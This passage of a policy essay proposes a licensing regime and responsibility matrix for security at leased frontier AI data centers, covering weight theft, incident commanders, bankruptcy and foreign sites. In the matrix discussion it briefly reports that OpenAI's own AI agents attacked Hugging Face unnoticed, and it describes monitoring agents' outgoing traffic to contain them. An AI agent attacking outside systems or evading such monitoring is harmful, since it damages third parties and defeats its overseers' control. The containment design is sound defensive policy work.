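A separate proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would have US companies notify the government of large data centers, frontier training runs and big foreign computing jobs. The notices are meant to prevent secret training, but a security regulator would also learn from them when a new model had arrived. The regulator would have to keep the notices confidential, because owners such as Hut 8 don't name their tenants publicly.

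Too many notices could make the important ones easy to miss. When a fund sells 2% of its stake to a pension scheme, security at the site doesn't change, so the duty to notify should cover only changes in who can perform a security function or give orders to someone who does.

### Exercises, an incident commander and power to step in

Companies that have never dealt with each other in an emergency will lose time finding the right person to contact. A license could require them to rehearse an emergency together every year. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends response plans for events specific to AI, such as stolen weights and tampered checkpoints, and warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. In a rehearsal, the companies would have to argue about that cost before a real attack.

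The regulator should choose the scenario for the exercise, because the parties might pick an easy one and overestimate their security. Lessons from the exercise could also help other sites. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends a center, set up by the Department of Homeland Security, where developers, data-center operators and security agencies share information about attacks. The federal AI Action Plan already calls for a similar center, but for critical infrastructure sectors that use AI rather than for the companies that develop it.

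Someone also needs the authority to order a response to an incident. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advised developers to decide in advance what would trigger a response and who could order it. CoSAI lets an incident commander halt an AI agent within ten seconds of a safety violation, but an emergency shutdown requires a senior executive's authorization. Both approaches assume that the person giving the order and the people carrying it out work for the same organization, or at least on the same system.

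At a leased site, the license would name a commander on each shift who could order all the companies to close doors, freeze administrators' accounts or cut network connections. The commander would normally come from the cloud provider, which can monitor the network and cut connections. The developer could still withdraw its keys at any time, and the commander would have no right to read the weights.

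The main danger is that companies will hesitate to disconnect computers. At Anthropic's initial rate, each hour of lost computing costs about $1.7 million, and CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI gives it no clear right to disconnect a customer on its own suspicion. The license could protect any company that obeys the commander in good faith from claims for, say, the first four hours. After that, the developer would have to agree to the order or the regulator would decide. This protection might encourage false alarms, so the commander should have to record the reason for each order.

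If a company can no longer do its job, the regulator could appoint another to step in. The replacement would have to be on standby, with staff who know the site and have passed background checks, and someone would have to pay for them. It should control the doors, cooling and machines but not the encryption keys, because otherwise a government could use a security failure to take the model.

### A sample matrix

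The table is one possible matrix for a site with a separate owner, cloud provider and developer, where the developer rents bare-metal servers.

| Task | Acts | Checks | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter and doors | Facility owner | Cloud provider, by comparing badges with its current staff list | Facility owner |
| Remote hands | Owner's technicians, on the provider's written order | Cloud provider, by escorting them | Cloud provider |
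| Power and cooling controls | Facility owner | Cloud provider, by comparing chip temperatures with the owner's readings | Facility owner |
| Hardware receipt and disposal | Cloud provider | Developer, by matching serial numbers | Cloud provider |
| Firmware | Cloud provider | Developer, through attestation where the chips allow it | Cloud provider |
| Cluster network | Cloud provider | Developer, by testing whether outsiders can reach its machines | Cloud provider |
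| Decryption keys | Developer | Outside assessor | Developer |
| Checkpoints | Developer encrypts them and lists every copy | Cloud provider, by searching its storage for unlisted copies | Developer |
| Containment of the developer's AI agents | Developer | Cloud provider, by watching outgoing traffic | Developer |
| Logs | Each company, for its own systems | Outside assessor | Cloud provider, for reporting any missing records |
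| Any task not listed | Company that controls the equipment | Outside assessor | The same company, or the cloud provider if control is shared |

In the remote-hands row, the owner employs the technicians, but the provider decides which servers they open and answers for their work. Thiergart and colleagues go further and require two people with the highest clearance to be present in protected rooms at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a constant escort. A plumber called to a coolant leak at 3 a.m. would have to wait for an escort, so the row should also name the company that keeps escorts on duty at night.

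Cooling deserves its own row because outsiders can attack it without touching a server. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes an October 2026 attack on the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, which raised temperatures and forced shops to throw away stock. At a data center, an attacker might also falsify the owner's temperature readings. The provider's chips have their own sensors, so comparing their readings with the owner's could reveal the attack.

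Thiergart and colleagues want a sample of accelerators tested on arrival to confirm that their security features work. The provider buys the chips, but the developer relies on those features, so the developer should see the results.

The row for AI agents gives the provider a modest role because the developer knows what it told its agents to do and can stop them. The developer should keep the records that CoSAI recommends, including the tools each agent used, messages between agents and attempts to cross a boundary. But OpenAI missed warning signs when its own agents attacked Hugging Face, and a provider watching from outside might have noticed connections to unexpected places. The provider could see only the destination and volume of encrypted traffic, so it would catch a large theft more easily than a few careful login attempts.

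Each company would send copies of its logs to an outside archive within minutes. An intruder with full control of one company's systems could then stop new records from reaching the archive but could not erase those already there. The provider would be responsible for noticing if the developer's logs stopped, but not for what they contained.

### A new tenant arrives

The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that Musk met with Anthropic's senior staff to learn how they made Claude good for humanity, the week before Anthropic's deal to use Colossus 1. He had called the company "evil" earlier in the year. A license would also have made Anthropic and Musk's company agree on who secures the firmware and who controls badge access.

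The rows for the fence, power and cooling could stay as they were. The machine rows would need new work, because the previous user had full control of the servers. SpaceX would have to restore the firmware, remove old accounts and clear the drives, and Anthropic would check this work before sending any keys. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the site contains several types of GPU, so the firmware row would need an entry for each type.

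The devices handle this case well if the regulator already knows the site, but less well when a tenant sublets. If a developer rents from Microsoft and Microsoft rents from a neocloud, the duty to give notice has to fall on both the developer and whoever gives it access.

### The cloud provider goes bankrupt

Suppose a heavily indebted neocloud runs out of money. Its engineers start to leave, it stops paying rent, and its lenders want to sell the servers, some of which contain copies of the weights.

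If one party goes bankrupt, US law limits what the others can do. A customer generally can't cancel a contract just because its supplier has filed for bankruptcy. The government can't withdraw a license solely for that reason either. In 2003, the Supreme Court ruled against the Federal Communications Commission for canceling a bankrupt phone company's licenses. But a regulator can still enforce safety rules against a bankrupt company. The step-in power should therefore depend on missed security duties, such as an empty guard post or logs that stop, and not on the bankruptcy itself.

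If Microsoft used the full 30 days it has to take over Nscale's lease in Ward County, someone would have to run the management plane in the meantime. The license could require each cloud provider to set aside enough money for a substitute to run the site for 90 days. Lenders would have to accept that nobody may remove a server until the developer confirms the drives are clean. Katten already advises data-center lenders to write export controls into their loan terms, and lenders could add these duties too.

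The developer should withdraw its keys, move to another site if it can, and assume that whatever it left behind may have been altered. *AI Integrity* recommends comparing running weights with a signed fingerprint of the authorized version. That check would show whether anyone had tampered with the weights during the handover, but not whether anyone had copied them. The devices would help most in this case, though it is also where an untested substitute is most likely to work poorly.

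### A training run spans two sites

Suppose a developer trains one model at two sites with different owners and different cloud providers. Each site has an approved matrix, but neither matrix covers the fiber-optic cable between them. The developer is the only company with a contract at both ends, so it should be responsible for the link, including the encryption equipment at each end and the firm that maintains the cable. Each site would still need its own commander, who could disconnect that site, but only the developer's officer could stop the whole run.

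Thiergart and colleagues would confine the systems that use the weights to one building and cap the speed at which data can leave it, with larger transfers carried on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could make training across sites infeasible, but suggest that some kinds of cross-site training might work with a daily delivery of drives. At SL5, the problem may therefore disappear because developers can't train across sites over a cable, though the cable will probably remain at lower levels.

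Linking sites is hard even with a single owner. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Frontier runs across unrelated owners may therefore be rare for now, and a regulator could handle them case by case. But it should count linked sites as one when deciding whether a license is needed, as the November export rule does for sites that act as a single whole in sharing resources, balancing workloads or copying data.

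### The host competes with the developer

The matrix works worst at Colossus, where SpaceX would both carry out and be accountable for most of the duties while training a rival to Claude. The developer's checks and the outside assessor matter more there. SpaceX's staff could also learn about Anthropic's business from its power use and network traffic, and no approved document can prevent that.

SpaceX does have a strong reason not to steal from Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it now earns more than half its money from renting computing power to the two companies, and a proven theft could end that business. But the incentive could weaken if Grok became more valuable than the rent, and a theft that nobody could prove would not put the rent at risk.

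A license could reduce the risk with a few changes to the standard matrix:

- Staff who manage Anthropic's machines may not work on Grok, and SpaceX gives the assessor a list of who is on each team.
- The incident commander for Anthropic's share comes from an independent firm, so that a competitor can't shut down Claude under the pretext of an emergency.
- If the agreement ends, SpaceX can't reuse a server until Anthropic has confirmed that its data is gone.

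A substitute would find it difficult to step in, because it would have to replace the whole operation at once. In this arrangement, confidential computing would probably do more to close the gaps than any license clause.

### Would the companies just fill in forms?

Companies can produce an excellent matrix without changing anything they do. The Foundation for American Innovation found that developers and data-center operators either treat AI sites like ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis for assessing them. An inspector might therefore confirm that Oracle is responsible for the cluster network without knowing what would make it secure.

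Random tests would help where the task is simple. If 5% of departed technicians' badges still worked, an inspector who tried 60 of them would find at least one working badge about 95% of the time, whatever was written in the matrix. Heim and colleagues criticized earlier AI rules for lacking this kind of spot check. Tests of a cluster network take more skill and can interrupt an expensive training run, so compliance that exists only on paper is likely to last longest there.

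### What about leases already signed?

Oracle's lease at Abilene runs for 15 years. A landlord that knows its tenant can't leave could demand a high price for signing a new security agreement. This is the strongest reason to bind the landlord by law instead of telling the tenant to get the landlord's consent. The lease would still determine who pays for better doors, and the parties would probably argue about it.

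The government could phase the duties in. The November export rule gave existing arrangements 90 days to obtain a license, which is enough time to write a matrix and name a commander but not to rebuild a data hall. Thiergart and colleagues focused their first draft on measures that need years of planning, because these can't be added at short notice. Construction requirements could therefore wait until the next expansion or refit.

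Some sites may never qualify for a license. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that chip owners could keep their chips but would have to move them if nobody could secure the building. The agreement has a different goal, restricting AI development, but a license could include the same requirement. The building's owner would then risk losing its tenant, which would give it some reason to cooperate.

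### Would rivals learn each other's secrets?

Crusoe is building for both OpenAI and Microsoft in Abilene. If all the companies at a campus shared one complete matrix, each tenant could learn when the other's hardware arrived, how many checkpoints it kept and which defenses it lacked. Each tenant should therefore have its own matrix and see only the rows that affect it. Both could receive the same inspection result for the shared fence.

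The regulator would still see everything, and its files would describe the weak points of every frontier site in the country. A foreign intelligence service would want those files almost as much as the model weights. The regulator should therefore keep the detailed records at the sites, where its inspectors can read them, and itself hold only names, dates and results. This would slow its work and make sites harder to compare, but if it held all the records centrally, a single breach could expose every site.

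### Can a license reach foreign sites?

An American regulator can set conditions on chip exports to a data center in Abu Dhabi, even though it can't take over the building or inspect it without permission. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), approval of some chip exports depends on whether the foreign recipient checks its customers and blocks unauthorized remote access. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the Senate's annual defense bill includes a version of the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track the location of exported chips. Tracking would help a developer confirm that the chip receiving its key is still in the approved building.

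This leverage is strongest before delivery. Afterward, the government can block further shipments but can't easily retrieve the chips already delivered. The other route is to forbid the developer to put covered weights in any site that lacks an equivalent agreement. An American developer could not escape that rule by renting abroad, though a foreign one could. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of computing will succeed only if several countries adopt it, since otherwise the work will move to the least demanding country.

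A foreign host's government could also order it to give access to the site. Some newer leases already set out how a landlord must handle requests from law enforcement, and a matrix for a foreign site should do the same. The matrix should also cover the loss of the site. WilmerHale reports that in March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. A developer with weights in such a building would need one named person in another country with the authority to withdraw the keys.
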